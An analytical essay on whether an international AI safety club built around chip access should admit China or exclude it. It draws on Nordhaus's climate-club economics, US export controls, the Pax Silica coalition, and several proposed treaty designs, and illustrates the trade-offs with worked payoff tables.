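# Should an International AI Safety Club Admit China or Be Built Against It?

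## What is an AI safety club, and why does China's membership matter?

An AI safety club is a group of states that accept common safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and withhold some benefit from states that do not. The rules might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to let inspectors check what a data centre is computing. The benefit might be advanced chips, access to the best models, or the right to sell AI services in members' markets. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2023, which differ most over China. Some would admit China if it followed the rules, while others are designed to hold it back.

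The rules would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that boundary moves as the technology advances, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose leaders came from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips give governments a means of control because they are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and a state can stop them at the border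 through export controls, which are laws that forbid or require a licence for the sale of listed goods or services to listed countries or users.

The reason to want common rules at all is catastrophic risk: the risk of mass-casualty harm or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or war. Misuse includes biological weapons and large cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it; the same experts, on evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems of that time could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities. War could follow if one power feared that a rival's AI was about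 to give it a decisive advantage. Several of these harms cross borders. A pathogen that someone designs in one country infects people in others, malicious code can reach any connected network, and a system able to copy itself need not stay where its developer built it. (A faulty AI tool in one country's hospitals is a domestic matter, and nobody needs a club for that.)

### Free-riding, and how a club answers it

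Protection against border-crossing harm is what economists call a public good. One country's safety does not use up another's, and nobody can keep a country that paid nothing from enjoying it. So each country is tempted to let the others pay, which is free-riding. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, measured how strong the temptation is for carbon emissions. In the simplest form of the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of

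own carbon price = (its share of world output) × (worldwide damage from one more ton)

because it ignores the damage that falls on everyone else. Ten countries of equal size would each count a tenth of the damage, and the world would then make a tenth of the effort that would be best for all of them together. With economies of their actual sizes, the figure comes to about 12 percent.

A treaty does not remove the temptation, because international law binds a state only with its consent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' emissions but did not penalise those that stayed out. As first designed, it would have covered 63 percent of world emissions. By 2012, after the United States had withdrawn, it covered barely a fifth, according to Nordhaus's magazine article *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology.

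Nordhaus's answer was a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price at home as their dues and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. A state joins when the penalty for staying out exceeds the net cost of joining.

In Nordhaus's own example, the club's carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, joining costs it $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and saves it $10.7 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. Staying out costs it $0.3 billion and saves it $7.3 billion, mostly through other countries' efforts, a net gain of $7.0 billion. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion worse off than staying out, so it stays out. If members charge a 4 percent tariff on outsiders, the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out. That is more than $8.2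 billion, so it joins. In the full model, it would also gain $36.7 billion as a member by charging the tariff on the remaining outsiders, which brings the total advantage of joining to $44.1 billion. Nordhaus modeled 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 regions of the world, and no region joined when the tariff was zero.

For AI, the dues would be testing, delayed releases and outside inspection, and the penalty would be the loss of chips, models or customers. The joining condition carries over from the climate case, but the numbers do not, and there are two reasons to expect a harder bargain. The first is that a modest tariff earns money for the country that charges it, whereas refusing to sell chips loses the seller revenue. Nordhaus says a successful club must be able to exclude outsiders at little cost to its members, and notes that most sanctions fail this condition because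 they hurt the sender too. His model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. The second reason is rivalry, because a country that slows its AI development while a rival cheats may lose its security, not just some money as in the climate case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which states skimp on checking their systems to preserve their relative capability. Fear of being cheated therefore makes joining less attractive, and better verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping the agreement, would reduce that fear.

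### Exclusion as a penalty, exclusion as a goal

Everything so far assumes a conditional club, which any state, including China, can join by meeting published safety conditions. Exclusion is a penalty that ends when the state complies. A denial club aims to keep advanced chips, models or know-how from China whatever safety rules China adopts, so compliance cannot end the exclusion.

Restricting access to chips can serve either kind of club. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a conditional club, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would withhold large quantities of the best AI chips from any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The paper contrasts this with existing export controls, which it describes as aimed mainly at limiting the ability of adversaries,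 particularly China, to buy or build such chips. Both block chip shipments, but under the agreement a state could have the restrictions lifted by complying with the safeguards.

Suppose, in the climate example, members charged the United States the 4 percent tariff whether or not it adopted the carbon price, and gave it none of a member's trade gains. The club would then give the United States no trade incentive to adopt the carbon price.

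| What the club does | US adopts the carbon price | US does not | Advantage of adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| Tariff only on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |
| Tariff on the US in either case | −16.8 | −8.6 | −8.2 |

*Billions of dollars a year. The first two rows are from Nordhaus; the third applies the same figures to an unconditional tariff.*

In the last row, the United States faces the tariff whether or not it complies, so it is poorer than in the first row but has no more reason to comply than if there were no tariff. Doubling the tariff would not change this. Similarly, a denial club gives China no reason to adopt AI safety rules, however much the denial hurts.

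A denial club could still be useful. It would work by leaving China with weaker AI, or with the same AI later, and its supporters can argue that this is safer than relying on promises. It would then have to be judged by how much it reduces China's capability and how China responds, rather than by the incentives in Nordhaus's model. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, is the existing group to examine by these criteria.

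A club is conditional, whatever it calls itself, if China would get the chips after meeting every safety rule. A group that published conditions no Chinese government could accept, such as a change of political system, would in practice be a denial club.

A third possibility is a club that requires shared values for membership but doesn't withhold goods such as chips from outsiders. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen international AI bodies and agreements by their rules of entry. It classes four as values-based, including the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 on human rights and shared democratic values, and the AI code of the G7 group of rich democracies. A state outside such a body misses the meetings and has no vote on the text, but it can still buy chips. Because the body withholds only a seat and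 a vote, it isn't strictly an AI safety club. The organisation in the paper's title, which China proposed in 2025, isn't one either, because it would admit any sovereign state without a values test. Like-minded members find it easier to agree but, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out, other countries may be harder to enlist later.

A club can also combine shared values and compliance as criteria. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a coalition of democracies that would make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards. The democracies would write the standards, and any company that complied could sell in their markets. A Chinese company might therefore qualify even though the Chinese government had no say in the standards.

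### Why China is the hard case

The choice between these designs matters for China because, unlike most countries, it builds frontier models. China ranks second in AI by most measures. It had about 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in 2025 data, compared with roughly three-quarters for the United States, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) summarised it, counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones and found a performance gap of 2.7 percent between the best of each.

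Chinese AI has lagged American AI by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With that lag, a dangerous capability that first appears in an American laboratory in January could appear in a Chinese one by August. Rules that bind only the United States and its allies would then cover the danger for only those seven months, unless the club also slowed China down.

Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it without being monitored. Gomes argues that a single jurisdiction's restrictions are unlikely to contain the spread of these models.

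Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the leading American models in one ranking of coding ability on its release in July 2026, and that Moonshot planned to publish the weights within two weeks. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found the model well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, but also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. In one run out of ten, it completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. This ability is modest, but a club whose rules did not cover Moonshot would have had no say over whether the company released the model.

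Open weights also weaken the incentive to join a club, because a third country denied the club's models can download a Chinese one for free. Chips are harder to replace, which helps explain why so many proposals depend on them.

A result in Nordhaus suggests that China's membership is more valuable in AI than in climate policy. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions in the simple model have two or three members, and when countries differ in size, the largest pairs with the second largest. Such a pair would leave most of the world's carbon emissions uncovered. In AI, however, the two largest countries hold about nine-tenths of the relevant computing power by Gomes's figures, so an agreement between them could cover most of what a club is meant to cover.

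A club that included China would also be an agreement between rivals. If members are rewarded with chips, admitting China would strengthen the country most able to benefit from breaking the agreement. Excluding China avoids this but leaves the second-largest source of frontier AI outside any common rules. Most of the disagreement between supporters of the two designs is about which danger is greater.

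### Two tests

The first test for either design is whether it lowers catastrophic risk compared with what would happen without it. The assessment has to cover misuse, accidents and war together, because a measure that reduces the risk of one can raise the risk of another. For example, denying China chips might delay a dangerous Chinese model but also make Beijing less willing to report an accident.

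The other test is whether the states a design depends on would accept it. A conditional club needs the United States to sell to China and China to allow checks. A denial club doesn't need China's consent, but it needs every important supplier of chips and chip-making equipment to keep refusing sales to China for years, at its own expense.

A design that fails one test can't make up for it by doing very well on the other. In Nordhaus's simulations with medium tariffs, a club that demanded a carbon price of $100 a ton produced a lower actual global price than one that demanded $50. The stricter rule cost so much that most countries preferred to stay out and pay the tariff.

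## How would a club against China work, and how much of one exists?

### The case for denial

The best-known plan for a denial club comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic. A passage in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting AI for military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

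Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off taking the same bargain, which for them means giving up the competition with the democracies. China could in principle join, but only on that political condition. Even if it tested every model and opened every data centre to inspectors, it would get no chips while it went on competing. The entente is therefore a denial club, though it would eventually offer its adversaries terms.

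The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reported that it was gaining support in American and allied national security and AI safety circles, and that the American research organisation RAND used the same name for it. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs called the view of international relations behind it "shockingly simplistic" for sorting states into good democracies and bad autocracies.

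People who worry more about accidents than about Chinese power may also have a reason to support denying China chips and chip-making equipment. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that keeping both from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully without losing the race. For example, a developer seven months ahead, the average American lead since 2023 according to Epoch AI, could spend four months on extra safety work and still be three months ahead. With no lead, any delay would put the rival in front.

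The argument holds only if the lead exists and someone uses it to improve safety. Chip controls can help only with the lead. Amodei looked to industry norms and regulation within the democracies for the rest, so by his own account a safety policy needs rules that bind American companies as well as chip controls.

Amodei's position had not softened by early 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, he likened selling advanced Nvidia chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged Amodei's new essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. If anything, Amodei now put more emphasis on chips. He called blocking their sale to China perhaps the most important single step available, and estimated that China was several years behind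 in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity. That gap is much longer than the seven months between the two countries' models, and the plan depends on the chip gap mattering more as AI advances.

### Who could cut off the chips

A coalition can deny China only what its members control. Denying it AI chips is conceivable because their supply chain has several chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that a buyer cannot avoid them. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from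 sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the most advanced kind.

| Step | Main suppliers | Government with direct control | Signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Yes |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | No |
| Manufacture of leading chips | TSMC | Taiwan | No |
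| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Yes |
| Specialised chemicals and optics | Japanese companies | Japan | Yes |

*The declaration in the last column is the newest agreement of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains.*

No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. Sebastian Mallaby pointed out at the Council on Foreign Relations that even the United States relies on Dutch machines and on factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American tools and software, so it needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer. The rule lets the United States block much of what its allies sell, but it works best when those allies enforce similar rules themselves,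 because their customs officers and licensing offices are on the spot.

A denial club has the same free-riding problem that Nordhaus described for climate policy. If one supplier sells to China while the others hold back, it gets the revenue and still gets most of the protection that the others' restraint provides. So the club needs a way to discipline its members, which is hardest to do with the most powerful one.

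China has chokepoints of its own, above all in rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and much chip-making equipment. A coalition that cuts off China's chips can expect to lose some of its mineral imports from China, so to work in practice it has to devote much of its effort to protecting its own supplies.

### What American law forbids in December 2026

Most of the denial that takes place today comes from American export law. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The department measures a chip by its total processing performance:

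total processing performance = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

Under the October 2023 version, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under the strictest controls. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The department long refused licences for such chips by default.

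In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause a shortage for American buyers, and may send China no more than half as many of the chips as it sells in the United States. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that companies may sell to China under these terms, and the newer Blackwell generation remains barred.

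These conditions protect American supply and keep the newest chips at home, but none of them concerns the safety of the AI that the buyer will train. A Chinese developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities faces the same terms as one that tests nothing. The H200 policy therefore fits neither club design well. It weakens the effort to deny China chips, and it supplies chips that a conditional club could have offered in exchange for safety commitments.

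Allies noticed the inconsistency, which makes the United States, the club's founder, a free-rider. Christopher Cytera, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, contrasted the H200 sales with American demands that partners coordinate their own export controls and investment screening. He quoted Pablo Chavez of another think tank, the Center for a New American Security: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

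While it loosened the rules on selling chips, the administration tightened those on renting them. For years a Chinese developer could rent time on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad that had bought them lawfully. No chip entered China, so the limits on shipments to China did not apply. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule against this practice took effect. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. (BIS is the department's export bureau, and an interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency has settled its last version.)

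The change affects how a denial club would enforce its limits. Customs officers can enforce a limit on shipments if they know where a chip went, but enforcing a limit on rental requires someone to know who is using the chip, possibly through a subsidiary or a reseller, for as long as it runs. Data-centre operators in third countries hold much of that information, so the United States depends more than before on cooperation from those countries' governments. The word "significant" could also allow smaller rentals.

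Congress may go further. In early December *The Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval. A year earlier, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. American policy has moved in both directions within a year, and China's access to chips has depended more on one government's decisions than on any agreement among allies.

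### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the coalition that comes closest to a denial club. Representatives of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, called it an "economic security coalition" at the Hudson Institute.

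Pax Silica grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. Ten more signed at a summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The European Union was also among the ten, and the European Commission signed for it. The founding declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

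Amodei had in mind an alliance of democracies, but this group includes Qatar and the Emirates, which are monarchies, and Kazakhstan, which has never had a competitive presidential election as an independent state. Writing before the June summit, Cytera found the membership criteria unclear and thought that agreement with Washington's foreign policy counted for more than industrial weight. Cytera reported that Taiwan and the Netherlands were only guests and that Germany was absent. The June signatures closed some of these gaps.

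The *Pax Silica Declaration* never names China, and its commitments are loose. Members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The closest the declaration comes to denying anyone technology is a sentence on cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies from undue access, influence or control, which leaves each government with its own export policy.

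Observers disagree about the purpose of Pax Silica. BABL AI's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative* reports that American officials presented it as a "positive-sum" partnership and denied that it was a bloc meant to isolate anyone. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, describes the aim as drawing a political and material perimeter. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is sympathetic to the group but lists preventing Chinese and Russian dominance of AI among its goals. Both descriptions, partnership and bloc, fit part of the evidence, because finding other sources of minerals does not keep chips from China, but joint enforcement of export controls would.

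The coalition took its largest step toward joint enforcement on 15 November 2026, at a meeting that Helberg convened in San Francisco. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some early reports listed only nine. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), for example, omits Singapore. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days.

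The signatories agreed on what they want to protect, which the State Department divides into two categories, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains depend on, and whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could create a military or intelligence advantage, undue economic leverage or a security risk. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout, where earlier documents used "AI".

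Five working groups are to turn this into practice:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of SI in key sectors of the economy
- joint work on supplies for every layer of SI technology
- secure hubs, or "safe harbours", for the goods involved
- SI security and resilience

A shared definition is useful to a denial club because China can still buy a component that one member controls if another sells it freely. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, reported that the signatories had set no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. It added, citing the Financial Times, that some EU members feared Washington's rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) likewise describes political cooperation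 without trade bans or treaty obligations.

There is also little evidence that much money has been spent. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but the records that reporters examined for Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) did not show how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The project that could most clearly help keep technology from China is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama. It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and flag suspicious cargo for inspection. Bean pointed out that such tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips. The department offered up to $50 million for the project and closed applications in August. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times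 could not verify that anyone had received an award.

Bean considers Pax Silica the best-placed initiative of its kind, but wrote that it had produced few tangible outcomes and would lose ground if partners saw no clear benefits. As a denial club, it has a membership, a shared vocabulary and a plan for working groups, but members have no duty to refuse sales to China and face no penalty for making them. Two of the most important chokepoints, Dutch lithography and Taiwanese manufacturing, fall under governments that were not among the ten that signed in November, although the Netherlands had signed the founding declaration and Bean counts Taiwan among the participants.

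### Is there any safety condition in it?

The closest the signatories come to a safety commitment in the founding declaration is calling AI "a transformative force" and writing that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity. They do not promise to test for dangerous abilities, report accidents, delay any release or accept inspections.

The State Department's account of the San Francisco Declaration contains no such duty either. The fifth working group, on security and resilience, sounds closest to one, but the dangers in the declaration's definitions come from thieves, hostile buyers, coercive suppliers and saboteurs. Security in this sense means protecting the technology, whereas safety, for a club against catastrophic risk, means protecting people from it, including from a member's own models when they malfunction or when a terrorist uses them. Guarding the weights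 of a model that could help design a pathogen serves both aims, because a hostile group might steal them. But anti-theft rules would not address the danger if a member published the same weights for anyone to download.

By contrast, the companion *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Its signatories also encourage innovation in "trusted" models, both open and closed, and look forward to exporting their AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the commitment as a preference for pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement is not binding, so signatories may still regulate. But Amodei argues that democracies should use their lead to proceed more carefully, and the coalition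 that might preserve that lead has no mechanism for using it that way. Many of its members have also endorsed lighter rules.

Pax Silica is not an AI safety club of either kind under the definition in the first section, because membership does not depend on safeguards. A member could release a powerful model with no safeguards and stay in good standing, and China would come no closer to membership by adopting every safeguard in the International AI Safety Report.

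Governments have addressed AI safety in a separate declaration. Five days before the San Francisco signing, the Dutch foreign ministry published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. That premise fits a conditional club better than a denial club, although a declaration of shared responsibility falls far short of an enforced rule.

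### Leaving China out without denying it anything

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the body whose work is closest to a safety club's. It brings together government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

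China was not a founding member of the network. As with the values-based bodies described earlier, it loses little more than a seat at the meetings. The members run joint tests, compare results and publish much of what they learn, which Chinese researchers can read. The network therefore imposes no penalty that China could escape by improving its safety practices, and it does nothing to slow Chinese AI.

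Six governments are both founding members of the network and among the ten that signed in San Francisco: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Between them they have testing institutes and control several of the chokepoints, but no country's access to chips depends on whether its models pass the network's tests.

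## How would a club that China could join work?

Four proposals describe such a club in enough detail to compare. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries, as happens in civil aviation. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club that would begin with the United States and its democratic allies. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is the non-proliferation treaty for chips introduced in the first section. The most drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of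 Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text of a treaty with the United States and China as founders.

| Design | What members must do | Who judges | What outsiders lose | How China would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | License frontier models, their developers and large data centres | An international organisation audits countries; national regulators inspect companies | Markets for AI products, possibly chips | By passing the audit |
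| O'Keefe | Regulate the gravest risks, share benefits, control exports | Inspectors, fellow members and national intelligence services | Chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | Unsettled: membership may be for democracies only |
| Belfield | Meet an agency's safeguards and track chips | An international agency that can audit data centres | Large quantities of the best chips | By complying, probably after others have started |
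| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs, restrict some research, open chip clusters to inspection | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | AI chips and the equipment to make them | As a founder with a veto |

### What members would have to do

The designs differ most in how much outsiders could see of a member's AI industry. They would see least under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, in which each government would issue AI licences itself. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than a set amount of computation (the proposal's example is 10^24 arithmetic operations). Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The proposed International AI Organization would check whether Chinese and American regulators had the legal powers and skill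 to inspect companies such as Moonshot and Google, but would not normally inspect the companies itself. The rules would cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

Countries already enforce common aviation rules by controlling access to their markets. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft and crew certificates only if the standards behind them are at least as strict as the agency's. China therefore has experience of enforcing common rules this way.

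Belfield wants an international agency that monitors companies and computing clusters directly. It would start with remote checks, which can show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Later, auditors might open randomly chosen racks to look for tampering. Belfield treats full inspection as a distant goal, because members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for the proposal, agreed on standard inspection terms only thirteen years after it was founded.

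Under O'Keefe's plan, the common rules would cover only models whose abilities threaten global security, and each member would regulate other models as it liked. Compliance would be checked through visits by the organisation's own experts, reviews by other members, and whatever the intelligence services of powerful members found out. States that gain most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members, for example through subsidised access to models or cash. China would probably be a contributor, which would make joining more expensive.

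The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training at the level where Trager's licensing would begin. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. The draft would also forbid some research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, and a cap on computation alone would soon stop very little.

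### How China would get in

Under the certification scheme, members would accept Chinese AI products and goods made with Chinese AI if China's regulators passed the audit. Trager and colleagues leave it to members whether to control chip exports. If members do, certification would be "a necessary, not a sufficient, condition" for receiving chips, so China could pass the audit and still be denied them. They explain that additional factors appear to determine the current restrictions.

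O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to look at first like CoCom, the committee where Western governments agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe would open membership to most states that accept the terms, but does not settle whether to limit it to democracies. That limit would make Chips for Peace a denial club for China.

Belfield's agreement would let China join by complying with its terms. But he doubts that China would be in the agency at the start, because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to the existing chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage.

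In the same paper, Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a joint project, which might in time become the only buyer of the newest chips. He thinks the project probably wouldn't invite adversaries, because they might steal from it. He writes that the project and the Secure Chips Agreement would both reinforce a situation in which chip restrictions keep China from competing at the frontier. If governments adopted both ideas, China could satisfy the agency and still be unable to buy the best chips, because they would be reserved for the allied project.

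Under the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would be the first two members of an executive council that acts by consensus, so China would not have to apply. Each could veto decisions of the technical body. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a party, so the draft proposes an arrangement for chips similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says that it follows the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

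### When would joining be worth it to China?

Nordhaus's climate club rests on a comparison between the penalty for staying out and the cost of joining. For a club that offers chips to a rival, the comparison needs two more terms, because the members may not deliver and because inspection is a danger in itself. Let V be the value to China of the access on offer, p the chance that members grant this access and keep it open, C the cost of following the rules, and S the security cost of inspection. China gains by joining if

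p × V > C + S

China bears the costs on the right-hand side whether or not the members keep their word. In Nordhaus's model p is in effect 1, because a country that joins stops paying the tariff. In a denial club p is 0, so China would not join however much it wanted the chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 20 and S is 30, so China gives up 50 by joining. If access is worth 100, joining is worthwhile only if China believes its chance of getting and keeping access is above 0.5. If access is worth 60, that chance must be above 0.83. If access is worth 50, China only breaks even when access is guaranteed, and if it is worth less, China is worse off joining even with a guarantee.

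| Value of access (V) | Chance needed if inspection costs 30 | Chance needed if inspection costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | above 0.33 | above 0.20 |
| 100 | above 0.50 | above 0.30 |
| 60 | above 0.83 | above 0.50 |
| 50 | no promise is enough | above 0.60 |
| 40 | no promise is enough | above 0.75 |

*Illustrative figures. The cost of following the rules is 20 throughout.*

Reducing the cost of inspection greatly lowers the trust that China needs. If access is worth 60, cutting the inspection cost from 30 to 10 lowers that trust as much as raising the value of access to 100 would.

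What makes inspection costly to China is partly the risk that inspectors learn how its companies train their models. It is also military. Scher and colleagues want members to gather their chips into declared sites partly because such sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A Chinese general would read a register of those sites as a list of targets. (American generals would have the same worry about theirs.)

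Certifying countries keeps S low, since Chinese officials would do most of the inspecting in China. But American officials would have to trust the Chinese regulator, and the less they trusted it, the more readily they would stop the chips at the first rumour of cheating. So a design that lowers S can also lower p. Whether technical checks could avoid this trade-off depends on how much they can prove without exposing secrets.

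### Why the offer loses value

For China, access is worth the difference between what it could do with the club's chips and what it could do without them. Suppose the best foreign chips are worth 150 to China, and its own chips, together with whatever it can smuggle or rent, are worth 50. Access is then worth 100. If China's alternatives improve to 90, access is worth 60, and the chance that China needs rises from 0.5 to 0.83, even though the members' offer has not changed.

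O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that if China built an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted. Belfield, writing the same year, thought such independence was years if not decades away. He argued that governments could therefore put off a decision on the Secure Chips Agreement and tighten the existing controls in the meantime, keeping the option of using them as leverage later.

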